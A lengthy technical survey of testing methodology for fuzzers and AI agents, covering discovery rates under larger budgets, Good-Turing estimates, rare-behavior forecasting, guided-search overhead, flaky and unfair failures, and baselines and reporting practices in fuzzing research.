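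The argument depends on a few types being common and a great many being rare. When Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 types with probabilities distributed this way, each doubling added about the same number of discoveries. They note that the rule fails if all types are equally likely or if only one remains. For a single type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, increasing the runs from 200 to 400 doubles the chance of finding it, from about 2% to about 4%.

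The data have limits too. Böhme and Falk simulated the larger numbers of machines by recording ordinary fuzzing sessions and dividing every time stamp by two, four, eight and so on. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real runs would need more computing. Because LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, they also counted bugs by adding up first crashes in many different programs, rather than by finding one bug after another in the same program.

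The evidence on single programs comes mostly from code coverage and related measures. When AFL ran on six programs, the number of inputs that reached something new grew by a steady amount each time the budget doubled on three of them, and more slowly on the other three. On one program, libxml2, coverage growth unexpectedly sped up again late in the test, so a flat curve doesn't prove that nothing is left to find.

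Both fuzzers use feedback, so guided search slows down as well. But it can find the same failure types sooner, and even a small lead in distinct types can save many runs. In the example above, a guided search that found 2.63 types in 100 runs would have found only 50% more than random sampling, but random sampling would need ten times the budget to match it. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing fuzzers by how long each takes to find the same bugs.

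### Larger budgets and continuous fuzzing

Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports an extreme case from 2026. The team assembled 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects and tested them with Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer. Jazzer exploited eight of the vulnerabilities when it ran on three processor cores for 12 hours per target. It again exploited eight when it ran on 50 cores for 24 hours, with 33 times as much computing. On half the targets, Jazzer had reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes.

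Many of these vulnerabilities need an input with a precise structure, such as a valid archive containing a particular file path, and random mutation almost never produces one. If each run has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the needed input, 33 times as many runs make no practical difference. Team Atlanta's own system, Gondar, has language-model agents read the code and write inputs, which Jazzer then mutates. Gondar exploited 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities. With GLM-5, an open model, it exploited 35 for a total of $392, while the large Jazzer run cost $3,264. In the formula, more computing raises *n*, and a better generator raises the *p*ᵢ of the types that matter.

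Team Atlanta built both the system and the benchmark, and took 20 of the vulnerabilities from a competition that Gondar had helped it win. The result also doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of prior knowledge. Removing the agent that repeatedly revises its attempts cut the number of exploits from 37 to 18, but that agent also reads the code.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source projects continuously, in short sessions that usually run every day. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million of these sessions from 878 projects in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. Detection rates were high in the early sessions because many bugs already existed when a project joined. Coverage continued to rise after that, but the programs were also changing, so later sessions could find bugs that had not existed at the start. An agent's discovery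 curve likewise partly restarts with each update to its model or tools, because the update can introduce new failures.

Rarer bugs can survive a long time even under daily testing. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, cite an earlier analysis of OSS-Fuzz in which the median bug existed for 324 days before developers fixed it, although they usually fixed bugs within about two days of detection. Kato and colleagues train a model to predict the days when a project has probably gained a vulnerability, and add fuzzing sessions on those days. In a simulation with 968 vulnerabilities, this took 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule without predictions.

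Feedback can also help divide a budget between programs. Nikolić and Jain (2024), in *Fuzzing at Scale*, fuzzed thousands of Ubuntu programs and gave more time to those where coverage was still growing. Their schedulers did up to 30% better than giving every program equal time, a difference as large as that between good and poor fuzzers. A tester with several agents could similarly move runs away from an agent that has stopped showing new failures, without guiding the choice of configurations for any one agent.

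### Estimating the chance of a new type

A tester who wants to know whether to continue can estimate how likely the next run is to show something new. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

*f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in *n* runs. Passing counts as a type of its own.

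The chance that run *n* + 1 shows a type missing from the first *n* runs is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. The expected number of types that appear exactly once in *n* + 1 runs is Σ (*n* + 1)*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, because the single appearance can be in any of the *n* + 1 runs. Dividing the second expression by *n* + 1 gives the first. The tester can therefore estimate the probability that the next run shows a new type without knowing how many unseen types there are or how rare they are.

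Suppose 200 random runs of the report-writing agent produce 179 passes, 18 failures from cut-off answers, two from slow databases and one from an apostrophe. Only the apostrophe failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next run reveals a new type of failure is 1/200, or 0.5%. The tester should expect to make about 200 more runs before seeing another new type.

In this example the estimate is too high, because the agent has no fourth defect. Over many repetitions of the 200 runs, the estimate and the true chance would both average about 0.22%, but a single test can only give an estimate of 0%, 0.5%, 1% and so on. An estimate of zero is equally rough and does not mean the tester has found everything. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into types. If every failing run counts as its own type, the estimate equals the hit rate and never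 falls.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this and related methods from ecology to fuzzing. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare types a tester has found carry the information about those still unseen.

The estimate assumes that every run draws from the same distribution, which isn't true of guided search. A search that finds the apostrophe failure and then tries 50 similar names will produce that failure many times. No failure type then appears exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero even though those 50 runs gave no information about other defects. If a search instead avoids every failure it has already found, the estimate is too high, because most types appear only once.

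Guidance does not always make the estimate unreliable. Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias, which shrank as the number of inputs grew. But AFL makes a huge number of runs, whereas an agent search with ten generations of 20 runs can change its distribution completely in each generation. Even an accurate estimate would apply to the search's next run rather than a user's. A tester can avoid these problems by reserving some runs for random sampling and calculating *f*₁/*n* from those runs alone.

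### Forecasting rare language-model behavior

Good-Turing estimation covers only the next run, but a developer about to release a model may want a forecast for the next million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make such forecasts from small samples by using each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior, instead of only recording whether it did. If the behavior is a specific piece of text, the tester can calculate this chance by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive words or word fragments. The tester can therefore measure even a one-in-a-million chance without ever seeing the model produce the text.

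The method focuses on the queries with the highest probabilities. It transforms each probability *p* into −ln(−ln *p*) and fits a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

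A forecast from just two points shows how the errors arise. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for a query that is ten times as rare. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, from 4 to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19, so the worst of a million queries should produce the behavior about 6.5% of the time. If the highest probability in the sample had been 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the forecast would be 1.3%, so a modest difference in one query changes the forecast fivefold. Fitting the line to more of the top queries reduces this error, but the forecast still fails if the line bends beyond the sample or if users send different kinds of queries.

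The method is also less suited to long tasks than to single responses. Whether the report-writing agent saves a correct file depends on a series of actions and tool responses, so the tester can't read the probability of failure from the model's output probabilities. The tester would have to estimate it by running the agent repeatedly, and measuring a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure for one configuration would take tens of thousands of runs.

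### When guidance pays for itself

A guided search usually makes fewer runs than random sampling for the same budget, because choosing each configuration takes time or money. Let *r* be the full cost of a random run and *g* the full cost of a guided one, and let *h*ᵣ and *h*g be the two hit rates. A budget *B* buys *B*/*r* random runs, which find *Bh*ᵣ/*r* failures, or *B*/*g* guided runs, which find *Bh*g/*g*. Guidance therefore finds more failures only if

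*h*g / *h*ᵣ > *g* / *r*.

On the same budget, guided search finds more failures than random sampling only if its higher hit rate outweighs the reduction in the number of runs. In the 12-hour comparison of fuzzers by Kang and colleagues, this held in some cases but not in others.

| Fuzzer and environment | Gain in hit rate | Loss in number of tests | Crashes relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
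| QDFuzz, BipedalWalker | 3.07 times | 3.37 times | 0.91 |
| QDFuzz, MountainCar | 1.32 times | 1.38 times | 0.95 |
| MDPFuzz, BipedalWalker | 1.83 times | 1.24 times | 1.49 |
| QDFuzz, CARLA | 1.36 times | 1.09 times | 1.24 |

On BipedalWalker, random sampling found more unique crashes than QDFuzz in the same amount of time, because it ran 444,764 tests while QDFuzz ran 131,919. QDFuzz was more effective per test, with 5.56% of its tests producing a unique crash, compared with 1.81% for random sampling. A study that fixed the number of tests would therefore have reported a threefold advantage for QDFuzz.

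QDFuzz trailed random testing by a narrow margin. A random test took 0.097 seconds on average and a QDFuzz test 0.327 seconds. If the runs took equally long, QDFuzz spent 0.23 seconds per test on other work. With the same hit rates and extra work, it would have matched random testing if each run had taken 0.111 seconds. On CARLA, where a random test took about 18 seconds, a QDFuzz test took only 9% longer, and QDFuzz found more crashes on average. Results varied too much across its five CARLA runs to establish that lead, but its relative overhead was clearly lower.

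The same rule applies to each type of failure separately. Suppose a guided search triples the rate of cut-off-answer failures but leaves the rate of apostrophe failures unchanged. It will find far more failures overall, but any overhead will make it slower than random sampling at finding the apostrophe defect.

Some guided methods also have a fixed cost *F*, such as building a surrogate, before they find anything. Guidance then comes out ahead only if the budget exceeds

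*F* / (1 − *gh*ᵣ / *rh*g).

Suppose preparation uses as much of the budget as 50 random runs, and each guided run uses 4% more than a random one. If guidance doubles the hit rate, guided search finds as many failures as random sampling once the budget reaches 104 random runs. If guidance raises the hit rate by only 20%, it needs a budget of 375 random runs to catch up, so a tester with a budget of 200 would find more failures by sampling at random.

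### How much overhead a perfect tester could afford

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) calculates how slow a very good method can be before random testing becomes more efficient. The model divides all inputs into groups whose members either all pass or all fail with the same error. An idealized systematic tester tries each group exactly once, in random order, and spends *c* units of time per test. A random tester spends one unit per test but keeps retesting groups.

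Random testing finds more errors at first, because it seldom repeats a group it has already tested. With 1,000 groups of equal size, 15 errors and *c* = 2, the random tester has found about eight errors after 800 units of time and the systematic tester has found six. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and the systematic tester leads from then on.

If the aim is to test groups that together contain a share *x* of all inputs, random testing is faster on average whenever *c* exceeds roughly

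1 / (*ex*(1 − *x*)),

where *e* is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs the limit is 4.1, so a systematic tester competing with 10-millisecond random tests must take less than 41 milliseconds per test. For 99% it is 37. Staying under the limit does not guarantee a win. In Böhme and Paul's simulations for 99%, the systematic tester never stayed ahead once its tests cost more than seven times as much as random ones.

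A second limit applies when the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. With *T* units of time, *k* groups and a smallest failing group that contains a share *q* of all inputs, *c* can be at most

*T* / (*k*(1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*)).

This limit is much higher when errors are rare. In the most uneven simulation, random testing found fewer than three of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and a systematic tester could take 100 times as long per test and still match it.

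The ratio *c* corresponds to *g*/*r* in the break-even rule, but the systematic tester differs from a guided search in two ways. It never tests the same group twice, which no real method achieves, so methods that gain only by avoiding repetition must keep their overhead below the limits given. It also doesn't know which groups are likely to fail. A search with an informative fitness function can test those groups first, so it may be worth using even at a higher overhead. The model also assumes that a given input always passes or always fails, which is often untrue of language-model agents.

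### When each run is expensive

If a method takes ten seconds to choose a configuration, a 0.1-second test takes 101 times as long. When random sampling has a hit rate of 2%, guided search can't make up for that delay, because even a hit rate of 100% would be only 50 times as high. The same ten seconds add 17% to a one-minute agent run and less than 2% to a ten-minute run, so guidance has to improve the hit rate only slightly to find more failures in the same time. One extra model call per agent run adds roughly 4% overhead, which reduces a budget of 200 runs to 192.

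This removes the most damaging objection to adaptive random testing and to QDFuzz on BipedalWalker. But if the fitness is flat, even the eight lost runs are wasted.

Guided search can also take longer than random sampling, which a budget counted in runs or dollars doesn't show. A tester with enough machines can start 200 random runs at once and have the results in a minute. A search that learns from each generation of 20 runs has to do those 200 runs in ten generations, one after another. Splitting it into independent searches saves time, but they no longer learn from each other's results. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk found that 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries scaled little better than 32 unguided ones.

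Böhme and Paul propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to the systematic method once the expected wait for the next new group exceeds *c*. In their simulations, it usually matched or beat both methods. If the groups are equal in size, the switch comes when random testing has found a fraction 1 − 1/*c* of them. That fraction is half at *c* = 2 but only about 4% at *c* = 1.04, a plausible value for an agent.

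That early switch assumes a method that reaches a new group with every test. A tester looking for new types of agent failure has no such method, but can still compare the resources that random and guided search would need. If only one type has appeared exactly once in 200 random runs, the next new type is about 200 random runs away. If each guided run takes 4% more resources than a random one, guided search is worth trying when it has a realistic chance of finding a new type within about 190 runs.

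## Which discovered failures should count

Whether guided search is worthwhile depends on its hit rate, which depends on which failures the tester counts. A guided search can find more failures than random sampling in total, but fewer once the tester excludes chance results, known cases, impossible tasks and near-duplicates.

### Repeatable failures

Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time on every configuration. A tester who runs 1,000 configurations once each will record about 50 failures, even though those 50 configurations are no harder than the rest. If the tester re-runs those 50 once each, an average of about 2.5 will fail again, also by chance.

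Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 configurations contain a defect that makes the agent fail 90% of the time, while the other 980 still fail 5% of the time. Running each configuration once flags about 67, of which about 49 have no defect and failed by chance. Re-running those 67 once and keeping only the ones that fail again leaves about 19, of which about 16 contain the defect.

Noise affects guided search more than random sampling, because guided search uses each score to decide where to look next. If 1,000 configurations all have an average score of 50, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest score from one run of each will be about 18. A search that keeps the lowest-scoring configurations will keep that one and mutate it, and new configurations with ordinary scores can't displace it. If the tester runs it again, it will score about 50.

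*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes this effect in MAP-Elites, which keeps the highest-scoring configuration in each cell of its grid. When scores are noisy, most of the final collection can be configurations that scored high by luck. The paper studies searches for good robot controllers, but a search for failures also favors configurations with lucky scores.

The simplest remedy is to run every candidate several times and use the average, which multiplies the compute each candidate needs. Adaptive sampling uses fewer re-runs. It re-runs a stored configuration only when a new one competes for its place, and the new one must complete as many runs before it can replace the stored one. Another method, Deep-Grid, keeps several configurations per cell and lets a new one replace any of them, so one that scored well by luck doesn't stay forever. But good ones don't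 stay either, and the method struggles to converge on the best. Flageat and Cully count all these re-runs when they compare methods.

The tester can also wait until the search ends and re-run only the configurations it kept. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the re-evaluated set a corrected archive, and doesn't count these runs as part of the search because they only measure how well it did. Flageat and Cully use 512 re-runs per configuration, which is far too many for a slow agent, but three are often enough to remove the worst errors. Counting a failure only when at least two of three re-runs also fail removes over 99% of the chance failures in the 5% example and keeps about 90% of configurations that fail four times in five.

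Language-model agents are noisy enough for this to matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs and found that an agent's overall score from a single run per task varied over a range of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found less variation, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points when it repeated whole evaluations of two agents three times. When the judge model scored the same runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points.

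Stable overall scores can hide large swings on single tasks, because the swings cancel out. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, its overall score has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. Either model could have failed in a single run, but only Doubao's failure looks repeatable.

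*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If an agent fails 5% of the time on every task, this correlation is zero, and no search can find a harder configuration because all of them are equally hard.

Simulators also add noise, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky in this way. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky in a different set-up, and discarded them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*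 (2025) discusses running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when the two agree.

Some inconsistent failures should count, because a car that crashes in one run out of ten on some road has a serious defect. Some can also be made more repeatable. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) cut failing tests down to the events needed to cause the failure, using repeated runs to check that the same failure still occurred. On an elevator controller and a mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

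### New failures

Searches that learn from an agent's training log can inflate their results in two further ways, which Xu and colleagues identified while developing DreamTest. First, the log contains the failures of earlier, less capable versions of the agent. When Xu and colleagues re-ran configurations from the parking log, the final agent passed at least 71 of the 132 that had been recorded as failures. A method that treats the log as ground truth therefore gets credit for predicting failures that no longer happen.

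On the walking humanoid, at least 439 of 836 recorded failures passed when retested, but 406 recorded passes failed, so the failure rate fell only from 7.0% to 6.6%. If the agent had simply improved, many more failures would have become passes than the reverse, as happened with parking. Chance would produce nearly equal numbers in both directions, so many of the humanoid's labels may be noisy rather than out of date.

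The other problem is replay. Some searches mutate recorded failures and may submit the same configurations again. On DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers by camera, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new. Ranking fresh candidates with the same surrogate found 12.2 new failures, so comparing raw counts would have favored the search that found fewer new failures.

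Xu and colleagues therefore checked the surrogates' predictions against fresh runs of the final agent. For the search comparison, each method submitted 50 configurations, and the simulator ran each one once. A failure counted only if its configuration differed from every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. They repeated everything ten times.

DreamTest's surrogate is a *world model*, which learns from every step of the training runs to predict what the agent will observe and do next. For a new configuration, it simulates several complete runs and averages their predicted chances of failure. Removing these simulated runs cut its accuracy at ranking failures above passes by more than half on DonkeyCar. It made little difference on the humanoid, whose starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

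The table shows new failures per 50 runs for the best search with each kind of surrogate. The last column gives the number of failures that 50 random runs would produce at the failure rate measured by re-running the log.

| Agent | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Random sampling | Expected from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4.0 | 3.3 |
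| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | at most 0.7 | 6.4 |

DreamTest's lead over the next-best surrogate is significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid. All the good surrogates beat random sampling by a wide margin, even under the stricter count.

The DonkeyCar agent failed on 12.8% of the logged roads, but random sampling found less than one failure in 50 runs, probably because the random generator draws easier roads than those in the log. This explanation fits the low random failure rate that Biagiola and Tonella found for their driving agent. If random sampling had drawn from roads like those in the log, DreamTest's lead would have been about twofold instead of at least 17-fold.

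The comparison also leaves out training time. The best results used ten models, and each took about an hour to train for DonkeyCar. A ranking search, including its 50 simulator runs, took less than half an hour, so ten hours would allow roughly 1,000 random runs. At the measured rate, those would find up to 14 failures, about as many as DreamTest's 12.2. The models only need to be trained once, though, so DreamTest would find more failures than random sampling in the same total time as the tester ran more batches.

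Requiring failures to be "new" is also a weak requirement, because moving the parked car's starting point by a thousandth of a unit creates a new configuration. Nobody re-ran the failures to check that they recur.

### Fair failures

Rewarding a search for making an agent fail creates an incentive to make the task impossible. On the lava grid, all the failures AIProbe found came from tasks with no safe path to the goal, even though AIProbe didn't use feedback.

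Driving tests also produce many accidents that aren't the tested car's fault. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected figures from earlier studies on who caused the accidents. Other vehicles were responsible for 151 of the 192 accidents found by AV-Fuzzer, a guided tool. This also happens without guidance. In a test that placed other vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed, they were responsible for all 1,109 accidents. Vehicles that don't react to the tested car will cause unfair crashes however the tester chooses their starting points.

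One safeguard is to write rules for valid configurations. In the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella rule out parked cars in the target space and starting positions too close to other cars. These rules take almost no compute to check, but someone has to think of every way the task can become impossible. That is impractical for the CARLA tests of Kang and colleagues, where 66 numbers describe each configuration.

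They therefore required a second, separately trained agent to succeed wherever the tested one crashed. If this validation agent succeeds, the task was possible, at least in that run. On random configurations, the validation agents failed 0% of the time on MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% of the time on CARLA.

The check discards failures caused by a defect that both agents share. If a turn is safe at low speed but both agents learned to take it too fast, both crash and the tester discards the result. On CARLA, the tested agent failed on 7.2% of random configurations. The check would discard 2.5% of those failures if the two agents failed independently, but about 35% if the validation agent failed only where the tested agent did. This share could be larger for a guided search, which concentrates on configurations that are hard for any agent.

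Shared failures are a particular worry for language-model agents, because a stronger model may have been trained on much the same text and may misread the same instruction. A reference solution, such as the one ProbeAgent requires, avoids this problem because it shows that the task is possible and doesn't depend on another agent's judgment.

Another driver can be at fault for a crash that the tested agent could have avoided. If another car runs a stop sign and the tested agent crashes, the crash counts under this check when the validation agent brakes in time in the same situation, whereas Li and colleagues would blame the other driver. The right choice depends on whether the tester is checking that the agent follows the rules or that it copes when others break them.

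Li and colleagues also tested an assumption behind much guided search, that an agent which passes a hard test will pass an easier one. In their tests, a car must merge or cross while a second vehicle approaches at the speed limit and a third stands still beyond the junction. Moving the second or third vehicle farther away makes the test easier, because every maneuver that was safe before remains safe. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if, whenever it passes a test, it also passes the easier versions of that test.

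Five of the eight open autopilots tested were not rational, meaning that they passed a harder test but had an accident in an easier one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenarios. All four end-to-end autopilots, which run on a single neural network or similar system, failed this way, as did Apollo when changing lanes. A search that keeps moving the other vehicles closer would miss such failures because it never returns to the easier cases.

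However, most failures occurred where a search guided by a difficulty score would look. Cars often misjudged the narrow boundary between having time to go and needing to wait, and these boundary failures were more common than the irrational ones in five of the six affected combinations of autopilot and scenario. The result is a stronger argument against concluding that an agent is safe because it passed the hardest tests than against using difficulty to find a first failure.

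The eight autopilots also behaved inconsistently when a test began partway through a maneuver. When Apollo brakes from 30 meters per second, it passes through 27.5 and stops safely. When it starts at 27.5, it needs 26 meters more to stop. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *determinate* if it behaves the same whether it starts in an intermediate state or reaches that state during a run. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent that completes a run successfully would also succeed if started from any state along the way. A failure found by starting in the middle of a maneuver also doesn't show that the agent would fail if it reached that state by itself.

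### Different and representative failures

Failures can be repeatable, new and fair but still share a cause. Li and colleagues report that DoppelTest, an evolutionary tool for driving tests, found 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in vehicles that did not affect the tested car's decisions.

Researchers usually measure the variety of failures by clustering. They describe each failure as a list of numbers, use an algorithm to group similar lists, and count how many groups each method reached. The numbers can describe the configuration or what the agent did, and this choice can reverse the ranking of the methods. In Kang and colleagues' CARLA tests, MDPFuzz covered twice as many clusters of configurations as random sampling but only about a third as many clusters of behavior.

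Even measures of behavior depend on what the researcher records. Xu and colleagues used the car's path for parking, the height of the torso for the humanoid, and the distance from the center of the road for DonkeyCar. Forward and backward falls can look identical when only torso height is recorded. Xu and colleagues also padded shorter recordings with zeros to equalize their lengths, so two similar falls at different times may end up in different groups.

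The number of clusters matters too. Xu and colleagues avoid choosing a single number by reporting results for every number from 2 to 40. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every setting for parking and the humanoid. On DonkeyCar, it led only when there were many clusters, and several other surrogates covered more when there were few.

A more direct test of whether two failures share a cause is to fix one and see if the other disappears. If the tester raises the report-writing agent's 49-second limit and re-runs all the failures, those that now pass probably came from the limit. This works less well for trained agents, because retraining can change behavior everywhere. After Kang and colleagues retrained their walking robot on crashes that CureFuzz had found, random sampling found 48% more crashes than it had before retraining.

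A varied collection of failures still doesn't show how often the agent will fail in use. Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A search for the most likely failure can reward realistic conditions in its fitness function, so that it ranks a crash in light rain above one that requires fog, ice and three reckless drivers. The failure it finds is more relevant to users, but the search still doesn't estimate the overall probability of failure.

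Random sampling estimates the failure rate directly. If *n* random runs all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 200 clean runs, the bound is 1.5%. One failure raises it to about 4.7/*n*, or 2.4%, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*. The bound falls slowly as the number of runs grows. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety by ordinary driving would take more than 11 billion miles.

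Importance sampling can find rare failures with far fewer runs. For example, the report-writing agent's 49-second limit causes a failure in one production run in 10,000. Suppose the tester takes half of the test delays from production records above 49 seconds and half from the rest. About 100 of 200 runs would then fail. Slow delays are 5,000 times as common in the test as in production, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 200 = 0.0001, which matches the production rate, with a standard error of about 7%. Plain random sampling would need about two million runs to be as precise.

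If the search tries one kind of failure too rarely, the method's estimates are still right on average, but almost all of them can be badly wrong. Suppose apostrophes in names also cause failures in 0.1% of production runs, but the search tries such a name only once in 10,000 runs. Most batches of 200 runs contain no apostrophe and give an estimate of 0.01%, about a tenth of the true rate. One batch in 50 contains an apostrophe failure with a weight of 10, which raises the estimate to about 5%.

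A genetic search can't use these weights, because nobody can calculate how likely it was to produce a particular configuration. Li and colleagues describe an alternative called subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one run in ten has a delay over 20 seconds, one in ten of those exceeds 30, one in ten of those exceeds 40 and one in ten of those exceeds 49, then the probability of a delay over 49 seconds is the product of the four, or one in 10,000. The tester only has to estimate probabilities of about 10%, but needs a score that rises as runs get closer to failure. The length of a delay can serve as that score, but the presence of an apostrophe can't, because it doesn't increase gradually.

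## Baselines and reporting for agent-robustness papers

Suppose a new guided search makes an agent fail in 15% of runs, while uniform random sampling makes it fail in 2%. The guided search finds failures 7.5 times as often, but little of that gain may come from guidance. The agent might fail on 10% of independent draws from the search's own generator, and on 12% if those draws are mutated without looking at any results. The generator would then account for a factor of 5, the mutations for 1.2 and the guidance for 1.25. Researchers who compare the search only with uniform sampling can't separate these factors, and may credit guidance with the whole gain.

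### Five baselines

Each baseline in the table tests one alternative explanation for a guided search's success. All of them should use the same agent, oracle and total budget as the full method.

| Baseline | Question it answers | How to run it | What a tie with the full method suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | Are failures hard to find at all? | Draw each configuration independently from a stated distribution | The agent fails so often that nobody needs a search |
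| Independent draws from the method's own generator | Does the gain come from prior knowledge? | Keep the prompt, grammar or training data, but never feed results back | The generator did the work |
| The same mutations with feedback off | Does the gain come from guidance? | Mutate in the same way, but choose what to keep and mutate at random | The scores did not help |
| Evenly spread sampling | Does the gain come only from covering more ground? | Spread tests over the configuration space, ignoring outcomes | Variety was enough |
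| The strongest simple published method | Does anyone need the new method? | Use the current version with its developers' recommended settings | The extra complexity adds nothing |

Without the uniform baseline, researchers may not notice that a problem is easy. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, discuss an award-winning 2009 paper that used genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search, to repair bugs automatically. The first generation held 40 candidates. In half the cases, the search needed at most 41 evaluations on average, so it typically found a repair before evolution had begun. Researchers who use a genetic search on agents can make a similar check without extra evaluations by reporting how many failures the first generation contained.

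The most direct test of guidance is to run the same search with its feedback turned off. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues ran this baseline in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) on DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to learn which kinds of mutation work best on a program. They replaced the learned weights with random ones that changed at regular intervals and found no significant difference in code coverage. DARWIN covered 1.73% more code than AFL, the fuzzer it extends, but that gain may have come from varying the mutations rather than from learning which ones work.

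An ablation that turns off feedback should also stop computing it. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the ablated version in the released MDPFuzz code still computed coverage, which made it artificially slow.

How to spread samples evenly depends on the configuration. Latin hypercube sampling suits numerical settings such as delays. If testers describe requests by features, they can instead cover combinations of those features, as Sorokin and colleagues did for in-car assistants.

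An outdated baseline can make a new method look better than it is. FuzzJIT tests the part of a JavaScript engine that compiles code at runtime. Its developers reported 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli, an established fuzzer, on three engines. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the comparison, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an old version of Fuzzilli, although FuzzJIT builds on a newer one.

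### What audits of fuzzing papers found

Fuzzing researchers have audited their own field twice and found mistakes that agent testers could easily repeat. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers didn't mention how many times the researchers ran each experiment, which was probably once. Twelve of the other 15 didn't report how much the results varied, and the remaining three gave confidence intervals but no statistical test.

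Klees and colleagues then used more than 50,000 processor hours to check whether such faults could change a conclusion. They compared AFL with AFLFast, which changes how AFL chooses inputs to mutate, and usually ran each fuzzer at least 30 times for 24 hours. On a program called *nm*, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. The medians over 30 runs were about 450 for AFL and 1,240 for AFLFast, so comparing only those two runs would have wrongly favored AFL.

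The starting file mattered just as much. AFLFast's large lead over AFL on *nm* came from runs that began with an empty file. When both fuzzers started from a small valid program, AFL found a median of 23 crashes and AFLFast found 24. The results of agent searches that start from known failures or example tasks also depend on those starting examples, so every method that uses them should get the same set.

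Klees and colleagues also tried AFL with its coverage feedback turned off. On the video program FFmpeg, starting from an empty file, this unguided version found no crashes, while ordinary AFL found a median of 382.5. Starting from one valid video, the unguided version found 5,000 and ordinary AFL found 102. A good starting file apparently helped more than guidance did, but the 5,000 may include many duplicates, because AFL recognizes duplicate crashes by their coverage, which the unguided version did not track.

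Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers, drawn at random from 289 that appeared at seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023.

| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No effect size | 88% |
| No measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
| Fewer than ten repetitions in at least one experiment | 55% |
| No comparison with a relevant competitor or with the fuzzer the new one extends | 23% |
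| Unclear whether all methods had equal computing resources | 15% |
| Unequal computing resources | 5% |

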